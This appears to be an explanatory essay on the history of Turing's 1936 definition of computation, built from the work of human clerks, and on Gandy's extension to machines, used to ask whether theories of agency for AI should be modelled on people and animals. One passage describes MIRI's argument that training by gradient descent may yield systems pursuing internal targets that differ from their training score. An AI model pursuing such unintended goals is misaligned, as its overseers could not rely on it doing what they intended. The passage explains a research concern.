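# Humans and animals as the models for a theory of agency

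## Human computers, agents and the question of what a theory starts from

In 1936, a computer was a person employed to calculate by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. That year the English mathematician Alan Turing published the definition of computation that computer science still uses, which he reached by analysing what such a person does. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, would like a comparable definition of an agent, roughly a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. Such a definition will depend heavily on what it is modelled on. Turing's model was the human computer, as historians now call this kind of worker. Theories of agency have mostly been modelled on people and animals, but many of the AI systems that researchers now want to understand acquired their behaviour by training on text.

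### Computing as an occupation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*, many thousands of human computers worked in commerce, government and research, and the word "computer" came to refer to machines in the late 1940s and early 1950s. PSW Science's *The 2,132nd Meeting of the Society* describes how, long before then, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony used the division of labour, an idea he took from Adam Smith, to prepare nineteen volumes of trigonometric and logarithm tables for the revolutionary government. Sallie Pero Mead held the job title "computer" at the American telephone company AT&T until 1919, when she became an engineer, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026).

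The Mathematical Tables Project, which opened in New York in 1938, two years after Turing's paper, shows how little a human computer needed to understand. It was set up by the Works Progress Administration, a federal agency that found work for the unemployed during the Depression, and had a staff of about 450 at its height. NIST's *Prehistory*, a history by the US standards institute, describes how it worked. A planning committee under Gertrude Blanch, who had a doctorate in mathematics, worked out the procedures and put them on worksheets. Most of the computers only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two did division. Since the computers did not understand negative numbers, the planners gave them black and red pencils and hung a sign on the wall saying that black plus black makes black, red plus red makes red, and anyone with one of each should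 hand the sheet to Group 2. A person who followed the sign could get correct results with signed numbers without knowing what a signed number was.

The planners sent finished calculations to another group to look for errors, as NSA's *The Mathematical Tables Project* notes, but repeating a calculation two or three times did not catch every mistake. In the MAA's *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, David Alan Grier, a historian of human computing, explains that different people who use the same technique on the same calculation tend to make the same mistakes. Blanch therefore had the computers take the differences between neighbouring entries in a table, then the differences of those differences, and so on. If the table comes from a polynomial, the differences eventually become constant. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 have first differences 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and second differences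 of 2 throughout. If someone writes 17 for 16, the second differences become 2, 3, 0, 3, which reveals the mistake even if a second computer made the same one.

Turing described the work in similar terms in 1945, when he wrote that the machine he was designing would solve some of the problems open to "human clerical labour, working to fixed rules, and without understanding" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, 1997). His 1936 definition uses an abstract device, the Turing machine, which has finitely many states and reads and writes symbols on a tape, one bounded step at a time. The device is a simplified version of the clerk, who is the theory's *exemplar*, the existing thing from which the theory takes its concept and against which anyone can check that concept. Deliberately leaving out some of the exemplar's features is called *idealisation*.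 Turing's clerk never tires, runs out of paper or makes the mistakes that Blanch had to hunt for.

### Why anyone wants a theory of agency in advance

A theory of agency is a general account of what agents are and how they behave, whatever they are made of. It should let us determine, for instance, whether a system has a goal or only behaves as if it had one, and where an agent ends and its surroundings begin. There are many candidate theories. The draft *Taxonomy of Agents* points out that control theorists, who explain goal-directed behaviour by feedback, and developmental biologists, who explain it by many layers of self-regulation in the body, make different testable predictions about the same living things. The draft adds that the subject matters in practice because people now deploy AI systems called "autonomous agents", and anyone who is confused about agency will be unsure what those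 systems will do.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, made a more ambitious case in 2018. In a long research update published under the name of its director, Nate Soares, MIRI called its aim "deconfusion", which means being able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares uses infinity as an everyday example. At ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty, Soares no longer was, though he was no cleverer than they were, because Georg Cantor and others had since developed concepts that could be taught.

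Soares uses historical examples to make the same point about whole sciences. Michael Faraday found a wide range of electromagnetic effects using an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday and, in Soares's telling, put the content into three lines. Archimedes did useful work in what we now call integral and differential calculus, but some two thousand years passed before one person could simply teach calculus to another. On MIRI's reading, both fields could grow quickly only once the intuition had a form that many researchers could share accurately.

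The urgency comes from a separate argument. People can build a general intelligence without a coherent concept of optimisation, because evolution produced one with no concepts at all. Evolution selected genomes for how well they spread, but the brains it produced pursue things that only correlated with spreading genes, so people now eat ice cream and use birth control. Engineers who train a large network by gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of its internal numbers to improve a score, are also running a blind search, and may get a system whose internal targets differ from the score. Preventing that would require saying precisely what it means to aim an optimiser at something. Soares concedes that if pressed to explain "optimization" and "aiming", he would have to take care not to talk nonsense himself. This is why MIRI is interested in what it calls embedded agency, the formal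 study of reasoners that are smaller than their environment, have no sharp boundary with it, must reason about themselves and may have parts that work against each other.

The comparison with Faraday is weaker than it looks, because Faraday had magnets and coils to work with, and experiments on them would have shown if Maxwell's equations were wrong. MIRI wanted a theory of smarter-than-human machines, which did not exist, so the update uses living things as its examples. It bases its argument about misdirected goals on evolution and the humans it produced. When Soares asks what it means to reason about the real world, he compares the game programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which deal only with a board, to a hunter-gatherer with muddled ideas about a forest full of spirits. Only the hunter-gatherer counts as reasoning about the world. The model here is a person, though Soares does not present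 it that way.

The programme has had a mixed history since. The update announced new lines of work, begun in 2017, in which researchers would write software to test their intuitions and look for a more transparent alternative to gradient descent. MIRI kept most of the results private by policy. In December 2020 Soares reported, in *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, that this work had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI's older and more public work on the foundations of agency continued, and in the same year its researchers published two new mathematical frameworks, Cartesian Frames and Infra-Bayesianism. MIRI later put policy and public communication ahead of research. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee, giving a personal opinion, called the agent foundations team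 "a slam dunk at the time" whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI, and said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing.

The programme's failure is weak evidence about theories of agency, since outsiders never saw most of the work that failed. The term "deconfusion" remained in use after the programme ended. LessWrong's *Deconfusion*, an index page on the forum where much of this discussion takes place, lists posts up to October 2025 and now defines the term broadly enough to cover any subject.

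### An argument in four steps

Turing's case is an attractive precedent for anyone who wants a theory of advanced AI before such AI exists, but how far the precedent applies is debatable.

1. Turing published his definition twelve years before the first general-purpose electronic stored-program computer ran, so a definition can come before the artefacts to which people later apply it.
2. The definition did describe something that already existed, namely the human computer.
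3. Theories of agency also have existing things to describe, namely people and other animals.
4. Those may be the wrong things to describe if the theory is meant for learned systems such as language models.

No single author seems to have put these steps together, so the sequence is best taken as a reconstruction. The first half comes from historians and philosophers of computing, and the rest has to come from what theorists of agency do and what the new systems are like.

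The wait ended on 21 June 1948, when the Manchester "Baby" performed its first calculation with a program seventeen instructions long. But Turing's analysis had started from a child's exercise book marked off in squares, not from any computing machine then in existence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*. Ludwig Wittgenstein put it more bluntly in 1947, "These machines are humans who calculate." At every point Turing could ask whether a real clerk could do what his machine did, and whether the machine left out anything a clerk could do. The dates therefore offer much less encouragement than they seem to, because a theorist who defines an artefact with no existing counterpart cannot check the definition in this way.

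Charles Babbage's work is a second reason for caution about the order of events. According to the Computer History Museum's *A Brief History*, he conceived the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose programmable mechanical computer, in 1834. It was to have a memory, a central processor that he called the mill, and instructions on punched cards like those of the Jacquard loom, and its next action could have depended on the outcome of earlier ones. Babbage died in 1871 with a large model under construction, and nobody ever built the engine at full scale. Still, a detailed design for a general-purpose computer existed a century before anyone had defined what such a machine can compute. The definition therefore came before a working electronic computer, but not before the idea of a general-purpose one.

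The engine's influence on later work is harder to judge. Modern scholars first studied Babbage's drawings and notes in the 1970s, according to Scientific American's *The Origin of Computing*. Yet the general idea stayed alive at Cambridge, and people discussed it over meals at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre where Turing worked. *Turing's Zeitgeist* (Carpenter and Doran, 2014) counts Babbage among the things Turing knew by 1945, which leaves open what he knew in 1936. An electronic version of Turing's machine was more feasible in 1936 than the twelve-year gap suggests. Carpenter and Doran note that the parts were already available: magnetic wire recording (1898), the flip-flop circuit, which can hold one binary digit (1919), and electronic counters (1930).

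Historians disagree about whether the definition helped anyone to build the machines. Some treat the first stored-program computers as direct implementations of Turing's paper, while Corry speaks of a "purported connection". The disagreement does not affect the claim that a definition can come first, but it matters a lot to someone who hopes that a definition of agency will help engineers to build safer agents, because such a definition would have to influence the engineers' work as well as precede it.

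Theories of agency start from living things. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) observes that since the 1950s people have commonly described the goal of machine intelligence as a system with the problem-solving capabilities of humans. In *A Natural History of Agency*, Hallgren (2025) takes it as an axiom that everything we model as an agent exists in an evolutionary landscape, where it persists only if it copes with its environment, and he means this to hold beyond biology. The usual picture in AI safety is more abstract, but it is also an idealisation of a person making a decision. Its agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and picks the action it expects to yield the most of what it values.

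It is an open question whether any of this suits newer machines. A *learned system* gets its behaviour from training on data or reward, without a programmer writing the behaviour out. A *language model* is a learned system that developers train to predict text and then, usually, train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. It has no body to keep alive, and many copies of the same trained model can run at once, so a theory that took its concepts from animals might well not fit it. MIRI's programme offers little help here. In 2018 its researchers were not particularly focused on deep neural networks, the family that includes language models, and they expected a general intelligence built on the principles of the time to be too opaque to align.

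Unlikeness alone does not prove the exemplar wrong. An electronic computer is very unlike a clerk, the exemplar for Turing's definition, but the definition fits it well because engineers built the machine to do the clerk's work. Around 1950 Turing began his handbook for programmers of the Manchester machine by explaining that electronic computers were intended to carry out any rule-of-thumb process that a human operator could have done, "working in a disciplined but unintelligent manner". Nobody designed language models to satisfy a definition of agency. If they resemble agents, the resemblance came from the human-written text they were trained on and from later training in carrying out tasks, and it could be close in some respects and missing in others.

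## How Turing turned the work of a human computer into a definition

Turing needed a definition of computation because he wanted to prove that a certain task was impossible. The German mathematician David Hilbert had asked for a general process that would determine whether any given formula of a standard system of logic has a proof. This is called the Entscheidungsproblem, German for "decision problem". Writing down such a process would show that one exists, but showing that none exists requires a claim about every possible process, including those nobody has thought of. Turing proved in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) that no machine of a certain simple kind solves the problem. The proof would have had little bearing on Hilbert's question if people could calculate things that those machines could not, so in section 9 of the paper he examined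 what people do when they calculate.

Turing had to define what logicians now call an *effective procedure*, a finite list of instructions that a person can follow step by step without ingenuity. He warned that any argument about such an informal notion must ultimately appeal to intuition, which made it "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". He still supported his definition in three ways. He analysed a person calculating (the word "computer" in this analysis always refers to the person), proved that his definition agreed with a differently worded one, and showed that his machines could compute large classes of numbers, including π, e and every real solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

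### Squared paper, glances and states of mind

Turing began with the squared paper. Clerks sometimes use both dimensions of the page, for example to line up the columns of a long multiplication, but Turing thought they could always avoid this, so he replaced the page with a tape one square wide. He gave no proof and expected the reader to agree. A reader probably would, because a clerk could copy the rows one after another onto a strip, with a mark between them. The work would take longer but lose no information.

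Each square holds at most one symbol from a finite list. With infinitely many symbols, some would differ "to an arbitrarily small extent" and the clerk would mix them up. Turing made this precise in a footnote by treating a symbol as a set of inked points in a square of side 1, and measuring the distance between two symbols by how much ink must move, and how far, to turn one into the other. By this measure, any infinite collection of symbols contains pairs as close together as you like. The restriction hardly limits the clerk, because he can write several symbols in a row where one is not enough, as everyone does in writing 17.

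Long rows are harder to recognise, however. Most people can read 17 at a glance, but nobody can tell at a glance that 9999999999999999 has one more nine than 999999999999999. Turing therefore assumed a bound, B, on the number of symbols or squares that the computer can observe at one moment. A computer who wants to see more has to look several times. Turing did not give B a value, and his argument works for any value that stays fixed while the calculation grows.

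What the clerk does next depends on the symbols he is observing and on his "state of mind", such as knowing that he has a digit to carry. Turing assumed that only finitely many states of mind matter because, as with symbols, if there were infinitely many, some would be so close together that the clerk would confuse them. Here too, the clerk can make up for the limit by writing more on the tape. The argument is less secure for states of mind than for symbols, because nobody has a measure of the distance between two states of mind. The philosopher Michael Rescorla, in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, calls the phrase "state of mind" ill-defined and asks why we should assume that only finitely many such states are relevant.

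Turing gave a second version of the argument that does not rely on states of mind. A clerk can always stop and forget all about the work, as long as he leaves a note explaining how to continue. Turing imagined a clerk who never does more than one step at a sitting, so each note must enable him to carry out one step and write the next note. At every stage, the tape and the note together determine how the work continues, and another clerk could take over using only them.

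Turing divided the clerk's work into operations so elementary that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. In each operation, the clerk either changes one symbol on a square he is observing or shifts his attention to other squares, and his state of mind may change as he does so. He must be able to recognise the new squares immediately, which Turing took to mean that each lies within some fixed number of squares, L, of a square he had just been observing.

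Even when a clerk seems to jump straight to a distant square with a special label, finding it can be broken down into the same elementary operations as everything else. Matching a long label is itself a small calculation. Turing gave the example of a mathematical paper with numbered theorems. In a paper of normal length, readers recognise a theorem by its number at a glance. In an extremely long one, a reader who finds a reference to Theorem 157767733443477 has to compare that number with the theorem's own figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil to avoid counting any twice.

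### Adding one to 1011

A machine can now do the clerk's work. It has one internal condition for each of his states of mind, it scans B squares at a time, and its condition and the scanned symbols together determine its next move. The machines Turing defined earlier in the paper are simpler, since they scan one square and move one square at a time, but he said the difference was not essential.

A Turing machine needs only one working state, "carry", to add 1 to a binary number. It starts on the rightmost digit and follows three rules.

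| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | 0 | one square left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | none | stop |
| carry | blank | 1 | none | stop |

If the tape holds 1011, which is eleven, the machine reads the last 1, writes 0 and moves left, which leaves 1010. It reads another 1 and does the same, which leaves 1000. It then reads a 0, writes 1 and stops. The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve. The rule for blanks handles numbers such as 111, where the carry goes past the left-hand end and the result is 1000.

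A person could follow the table without knowing what a binary number is, just as the computers of the Mathematical Tables Project handled signed numbers with coloured pencils. The same three rules add 1 to a number of any length, even one with a million digits, because the tape stores all the digits.

Unlike the machines in Turing's paper, the one in the example stops with an answer on the tape, which is a later convention. Turing's machines were supposed to run forever, printing the digits of an infinite binary fraction, and he called a machine "circular" if it printed only finitely many.

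### The limits that Turing kept

Turing's clerk never runs out of time or paper, so the definition covers procedures that no one could finish. Mundici and Sieg (1998) point out in *Computability theory* that computer scientists need a further concept, feasibility, to pick out the functions whose values somebody can determine in practice.

Turing removed the clerk's limits on time and paper, but kept the limits on how much the clerk can see at once and hold in mind. Early in the paper, he wrote that the justification for his definitions "lies in the fact that the human memory is necessarily limited". If he had removed that limit too, every function from whole numbers to whole numbers would count as computable. A clerk with infinitely many reliably distinct states of mind could have a separate state for every possible question, with the right answer attached. He could read the question, enter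 the corresponding state and write the answer down. Removing the limits on time and paper has no such effect, because a clerk with finitely many states still needs a method that he can write down.

### What Turing proved and what he assumed

Wilfried Sieg's *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* (2020) reduces Turing's analysis to a few conditions on the clerk. Determinacy requires that his state and the symbols he observes fix what he does next. Boundedness requires a fixed finite limit on the number of symbol configurations he can recognise immediately and on the number of his states. Locality requires that he change only what he is observing and shift his attention only a limited distance.

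Of these conditions, only determinacy removes choice. Turing also defined "choice machines", which at certain points wait for an outside operator to make an arbitrary decision, but he put them aside. In a footnote, he explained that an automatic machine can replace a choice machine in searching for proofs by going through all the possible sequences of choices one after another.

Two claims then need separate support. The first is the thesis that a human computer satisfies the conditions. The second is the theorem that a Turing machine can compute anything that a calculator satisfying them can compute. Together they imply the *Church–Turing thesis*, the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything that an effective procedure can calculate.

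A small example illustrates the theorem. Suppose a clerk uses the ten digits and the blank, and takes in five neighbouring squares at a glance. He can then see 11⁵ = 161,051 different arrangements of symbols. A machine that scans one square at a time can pass over the five squares in turn, using its internal condition to record what it has found. It needs far more conditions than the clerk has states of mind, but still finitely many. If the clerk observes squares that lie far apart, the machine must also leave marks on the tape to find its way back. Turing left most of this to the reader, and Rescorla finds Turing's defence of the step too compressed to follow easily. Sieg regards the result as rigorous for calculations on a tape, and he and a colleague have extended it to much more general arrangements of symbols. He objects that Turing dismissed two-dimensional paper without an argument.

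No comparable proof is available for the thesis, because it is about people. Sieg responds by treating the conditions as axioms, so that one need only recognise that they are correct for the intended notion. Someone still has to compare the axioms with a clerk to do this. But the axioms make disagreement much more productive, because a critic who thinks that people can compute more than Turing machines must say which condition a person breaks while following a rule.

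Machines cannot test the thesis in this form, because it concerns what a human clerk can do. A device that printed an unlimited number of symbols at once would violate locality, but it would not show that a clerk could do the same. According to Oron Shagrir's *Effective Computation by Humans and Machines*, the dominant account is that Turing and Church were characterising what a human computer can compute. Szabo's *Human and Machine Computation* calls it a "clear misinterpretation" to read Turing as analysing machines. Turing's student Robin Gandy later took up that analysis, using physical limits in place of cognitive ones.

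### Several definitions, one class of functions

The American logician Alonzo Church proposed a definition before Turing did. It was based on Church's lambda calculus, a notation in which functions are the only objects and calculating means substituting one expression into another. In this notation the number 3 is the operation of applying any given function three times. A function on whole numbers is lambda-definable if some expression, when applied to the numeral for n, reduces by substitution to the numeral for the function's value at n.

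Kurt Gödel, the logician whose incompleteness theorems of 1931 had shown that formal systems of arithmetic leave some statements undecided, used equations instead. In lectures at Princeton in 1934 he defined the general recursive functions, whose values one can work out from a set of equations by simple replacements. Addition needs two equations, x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. The second equation turns 3 + 2 into (3 + 1) + 1 and then into ((3 + 0) + 1) + 1. The first replaces 3 + 0 with 3, which leaves (3 + 1) + 1, or 5.

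In 1936 the American logician Emil Post independently devised a model very close to Turing's machine, in which a worker moves along a row of boxes and marks or erases one box at a time. In 1947 he restated Turing machines as rules for rewriting strings of symbols. Sieg observes that this puts the state of mind physically into the string, in the spirit of Turing's note of instructions.

All these definitions describe the same class of functions. Turing outlined the proof for Church's version in an appendix to his paper. Such proofs show that each system can simulate the other. A machine can carry out substitutions on written expressions, and suitable expressions can describe how a tape changes from one step to the next. Mundici and Sieg report that the many different definitions proposed, including later ones, all characterised the same class.

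Logicians took the agreement between these definitions as evidence that they had found something real, because definitions made for different purposes were unlikely to agree by accident. Sieg cites a related argument that Gödel made in 1936. A stronger formal system can usually prove and define more, but moving to stronger systems of arithmetic adds no new computable functions. Gödel said in 1946 that computability was the first interesting notion about knowledge to be given an "absolute" definition, one that does not depend on the formalism chosen.

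Agreement can still mislead, as it did when human computers used the same technique and made the same mistakes. Church, Gödel and Turing belonged to a small community and had similar training, so they could all have overlooked the same kind of calculation and still produced matching definitions.

Gödel considered the proposal based on the lambda calculus "thoroughly unsatisfactory", according to a letter Church wrote in November 1935. At the time, Gödel did not regard his own recursive functions as a full account of calculation either. He thought one should begin by stating the generally accepted properties of calculation as axioms. Neither of the early definitions explained why a person could carry out its steps. Sieg notes that a single step in Gödel's equations may require recognising an arbitrarily large numeral, and Turing's rows of nines show that people cannot do this at a glance.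 The definitions cover the same computable functions, but only Turing's came with an account of the person doing the computing.

Gödel's opinion of Turing's work rose over time. In a manuscript from the late 1930s, he wrote that Turing had established the correct definition of mechanical computability "beyond any doubt", but he based this judgment on the definition's equivalence with recursive functions. In 1951 he called Turing's reduction to a machine with finitely many parts the most satisfactory way to reach the definition. In 1964 he credited Turing with an analysis of the concept of mechanical procedure itself.

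### Could a growing mind compute more?

Gödel nevertheless believed that he had found a philosophical error in the paper. In a 1972 note, which Sieg examines, Gödel took Turing to be arguing that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones. He objected that a mind in use is "not static, but constantly developing". In his view, people understand abstract terms more precisely as they use them, and they keep coming to understand new ones. The number of terms they understand is finite at each stage but might "converge toward infinity". In another version of the note, Gödel made the same claim about the number of possible states of mind.

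Gödel's candidate for such a development was set theorists' practice of adding stronger and stronger axioms of infinity, which assert that ever larger infinite sets exist. A mind that could continue the series by some systematic method might be able to calculate a function that no Turing machine can. Gödel conceded that nobody could yet state such a method, and that doing so would take a substantial advance in our understanding of the basic concepts of mathematics.

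Sieg replies that Turing never made the claim Gödel was attacking. Turing was analysing mechanical calculation, and carrying out a mechanical procedure does not, and should not, enlarge a person's understanding, because a clerk who discovers a new axiom partway through is no longer following the procedure.

Turing's paper leaves room for the kind of growth that interested Gödel. One of its examples is a sequence of 0s and 1s that no machine can compute. Turing remarked that, as far as anyone then knew, people might still be able to work out any given number of its digits, but not by a single uniform process. Sooner or later they would need "an essentially new method" to get further. His argument from the note of instructions also does not depend on how many states a mind has. It assumes only that a fixed rule leads from each combination of tape and note to the next, so it does not apply to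 someone whose rule changes as his understanding grows. Gödel's view of mathematicians is therefore compatible with Turing's account of clerks.

### Is the definition circular?

Rescorla accepts that Turing machines compute the right functions, but he denies that Turing fully explained what it is to compute with numbers. Turing machines handle strings of symbols, not numbers. A machine that turns 1011 into 1100 adds 1 if we read the tape as binary, but 89 if we read it as decimal.

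A strange enough notation makes impossible tasks look easy. Suppose every sentence of arithmetic has a code number, and let X be the set of code numbers of sentences provable from the standard axioms. If the axioms are consistent, no Turing machine using ordinary notation can decide which numbers belong to X. Now suppose we name numbers with strings of strokes, so that strings of even length name the members of X in ascending order and strings of odd length name all the other numbers. A machine can then decide whether a number belongs to X by checking whether its string has even length. Turing's conditions allow this because they restrict only how a clerk handles symbols, not what the symbols mean.

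The trick is useless in practice. To use the machine to check whether 57 belongs to X, someone must first find the string that names 57, which requires already knowing whether 57 belongs to X. Rescorla agrees, and requires that a clerk be able to work out mechanically which number a symbol denotes. But this requirement uses the idea of a mechanical procedure, which the definition was supposed to explain. The alternative is to allow only one notation, such as a row of n strokes for n. That gives the right functions, but Rescorla objects that it describes only calculations in that notation, while people have also calculated in Roman numerals and in the Babylonian base 60.

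How much this objection matters depends on what one wants from Turing. Rescorla concedes that Turing may well have analysed computation on strings, and Turing's original problem was whether a process could sort formulas, which are strings, into provable and unprovable ones. His answer, that no process can, still stands. He defined the rule-governed handling of marks, which is narrower than "computing with numbers", and the connection between the marks and what they stand for still depends on the people who use them.

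### Why the clerk was a good model

Turing could set aside Gödel's developing mind and Rescorla's strange notations because the clerk's narrow duties involve neither. He did not need a theory of how people think, and his clerk does not decide which problems are worth solving or when to abandon a method. The 1936 definition covers only the ability to follow rules, which Turing called "discipline" in a 1948 report that Sieg quotes. In the same report he said that intelligence also needs "initiative".

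It also helped that the clerk's rules were explicit and existed apart from him. If the clerk wrote 17 for 16, anyone could tell from the worksheet that this was a slip and not a different way of calculating. Turing could therefore leave error out of the definition without deciding arbitrarily which parts of the clerk's behaviour counted as calculation. Without written instructions, it is much harder to separate mistakes from the behaviour a theory should describe.

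Finally, people agreed on what counted as a correct result. Two computers who start from the same figures and follow the same rules must arrive at the same answer, and if they do not, anyone can check the steps to find out who made the mistake. Sieg notes that formal systems in logic were meant to guarantee this kind of agreement, at a minimal level that people can verify mechanically. The same standard allowed Church and Turing to compare their rival definitions by proving whether they gave the same functions. Theorists of agency cannot test their definitions this way because they do not agree on what the definitions should cover.

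## What changed when machines replaced human computers as the model of computation

Computer science students usually learn the Church–Turing thesis as a claim about machines. Shagrir quotes a programming textbook from 2000 in which Astrachan wrote that "from a theoretical standpoint, all computers have the same power", and by "computers" Astrachan meant machines. Shagrir argues that the meaning of "effective computation" changed after 1936. Logicians had used the term for what a person can calculate by rule, and computer scientists now use it for what any finite machine can calculate.

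The two meanings give two versions of the thesis:

- **Human version:** a Turing machine can compute any function of positive integers that a human computer can compute.
- **Machine version:** a Turing machine can compute any function of positive integers that a finite machine can compute.

Shagrir uses "machine" broadly enough to include people, so the machine version implies the human one. The reverse does not hold, because a machine might be able to do something no clerk can.

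Shagrir roughly defines a finite machine as one that works in separate steps and takes finitely many of them to complete any calculation it completes. It may have any number of parts, but only finitely many kinds of part, and each step consists of finitely many primitive operations of a limited number of types. He admits that "primitive operation" is hard to make precise. Many computer scientists doubt that anyone can define a finite machine exactly, because someone may always invent a kind that the definition leaves out.

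The logicians of the 1930s had good reason to care about people in particular. If a machine had given the right answers to Hilbert's decision problem by a process that no person could follow even in principle, they would not have accepted it as a solution. Computer scientists mostly want to know which problems machines can solve, so they naturally changed the model from a person to a machine.

The change was gradual. Hilbert's student Heinrich Behmann had already suggested in 1921 that a machine might one day carry out such procedures. In 1937 Church reviewed Turing's paper and described its definition in terms of a computing machine that occupies a finite space and has working parts of finite size. Sieg considers this a common misunderstanding of Turing, who had analysed a person. Shagrir defends Church, arguing that once we accept Turing's conditions, it doesn't matter whether a person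 or a device satisfies them. On Shagrir's account, the larger change came later, when people encountered machines that seem to compute without meeting Turing's conditions.

### Why Turing's argument does not cover machines

Turing's theorem applies to any machine that satisfies his conditions. But his reasons for thinking that a calculator must satisfy them apply only to people, because they rest on the limits of human eyesight and memory. A clerk cannot take in a long row of nines at a glance, but a machine could have a scanner for each nine. Gandy pointed out in a 1980 paper that crucial steps of the argument depend on the calculator being a person, and that we can imagine "a machine which prints an arbitrary number of symbols simultaneously".

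Textbooks tend to rely on two other arguments, that the different definitions of computation agree and that nobody has found a counterexample. The agreement is much weaker evidence about machines than about clerks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls inferring the limits of machines from it the "equivalence fallacy", and gives the example of Allen Newell, who in 1980 took the various definitions to describe the most general possible classes of machine. The definitions were meant to capture the procedures that a person can follow, so their agreement does not show whether a machine could do more than a person.

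The lack of counterexamples is some evidence that machines can compute only what a Turing machine can, and it becomes stronger as people gain experience with more kinds of machines. But it does not explain why a counterexample should be impossible. Gandy wanted an argument about machines like the one Turing had given about human clerks.

### Many changes in one step

Gandy's guiding example was the Game of Life, according to *An abstract model for parallel computations* (Sieg and Byrnes, 1999). The mathematician John Conway invented the game in 1970. It runs on a grid of square cells, each on or off, and has no players. At each step, all the cells update at once, based on their own state and the states of their eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise goes off. A cell that is off comes on if exactly three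 of its neighbours are on.

Here is one step on a small grid, with # for a cell that is on:

```
Before          After

. . . . .       . . . . .
. . . . .       . . # . .
. # # # .       . . # . .
. . . . .       . . # . .
. . . . .       . . . . .
```

The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. The cells at either end of the row have only one each and go off. The cells directly above and below the middle have three each and come on. No other cell has more than two neighbours on, so the rest stay off.

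Four cells change in one step. A thousand such rows, placed far apart on a larger grid, would change 4,000 cells in one step, and we could add any number of rows. Turing's clerk, who changes one symbol at a time, cannot do this.

He can still work out the new grid, but he must write it on a fresh sheet and leave the old one unchanged. Suppose he instead updates the cells one by one on the same sheet, from left to right and from the top row down. He correctly turns on the cell above the middle. The next cell to the right had two neighbours on in the original grid but now has three, so he turns it on by mistake. Using a fresh sheet gives him the right answer, but each step of the machine takes him at least 25 steps, and far more on a larger grid.

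The clerk's success with the Game of Life does not show that he could keep up with every machine that makes many changes at once. Gödel had suggested that a growing mind might go beyond Turing's basic steps, and Israel (2002), in *Reflections on Godel's and Gandy's Reflections on Turing's Thesis*, reads Gandy as raising a similar possibility in a very different way.

### Gandy's principles and his theorem

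Gandy limited his argument to devices that are discrete, deterministic and mechanical. He used "mechanical" in roughly the sense that nineteenth-century engineers did, and his example was Babbage's Analytical Engine. He left out analogue machines, which use continuously varying quantities. This restriction matters a great deal. Copeland and Shagrir point out in *Physical Computation* that one theorist described a Turing machine that can store any real number on a single square. The digits of one such number could hold the answers to infinitely many questions that no ordinary Turing machine can answer.

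Gandy replaced the limits of human perception and memory with two physical assumptions, that the parts of a machine have a smallest size and that no signal travels faster than light. Together they limit how many parts can influence any one part during a single step. Suppose a step takes a billionth of a second, in which light travels about 30 centimetres, and no part is smaller than a cube one millimetre across. A sphere with a radius of 30 centimetres has room for about 113 million such cubes, and this limit stays the same however large the machine becomes.

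Gandy stated his four principles in the language of set theory. In plain words, they require the following:

1. **Form of description.** We can describe the device by its possible states and one fixed rule that leads from each state to the next. In the Game of Life, a state is a pattern of cells.
2. **Limitation of hierarchy.** A state may consist of parts that themselves consist of smaller parts, and so on, but there is a fixed limit to how complex this structure can become.
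3. **Unique reassembly.** Each state fits together in only one way from parts of limited size, and these come in a limited number of types.
4. **Local causation.** Whatever happens to a part in one step depends only on a neighbourhood of limited size. For a cell in the Game of Life, the neighbourhood is the cell itself and the eight around it.

Gandy departs furthest from Turing in the fourth principle. It limits how much of the machine each change can depend on, but not how many changes can happen in a step. Turing's clerk satisfies all four principles as a special case in which only one small part changes at a time.

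Gandy then proved that a Turing machine can compute any function that a device satisfying the four principles can compute. In the Game of Life, for example, a cell's next state depends only on the cell and its eight neighbours. These nine cells are each on or off, so they have 2⁹ = 512 possible arrangements, and a table with 512 lines can give the next state of any cell on any grid. A Turing machine can go through the cells in turn, look up each one's next state and write the new grid on an unused part of its tape. In general, if neighbourhoods are limited in size and contain a limited number of types of part, only finitely many kinds of local change are possible, even when the number of changes in a step has no limit.

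Copeland and Shagrir stress that the full proof does more than show how one Turing machine can imitate several others working side by side. It also has to handle harder cases, where any number of parts of one of Gandy's devices work on the same region, for instance all printing on the same stretch of tape, so their changes may overlap.

Gandy's argument has the same structure as Turing's. He first claims that every discrete deterministic mechanical device satisfies his principles, then proves a theorem about whatever satisfies them. Turing's reasons for the corresponding claim were about people, so Gandy had to find new ones in physics. The definition of computation did not change, but applying it to machines required a new argument. Anyone who draws general conditions for agents from animals and applies them to software needs a similar argument.

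Gandy also believed that his principles could hardly be any weaker. If we relaxed one of them significantly, he wrote, "every function becomes calculable". Without local causation, for example, a step could depend on the whole state in any way. For any function *f*, even one that no Turing machine can compute, we could then describe a machine that turns a row of *n* strokes into a row of *f*(*n*) strokes in a single step. Copeland and Shagrir do not find this absurd, because they think "computable" always means computable with certain resources, and stronger resources naturally make more functions computable.

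### Machines that the principles leave out

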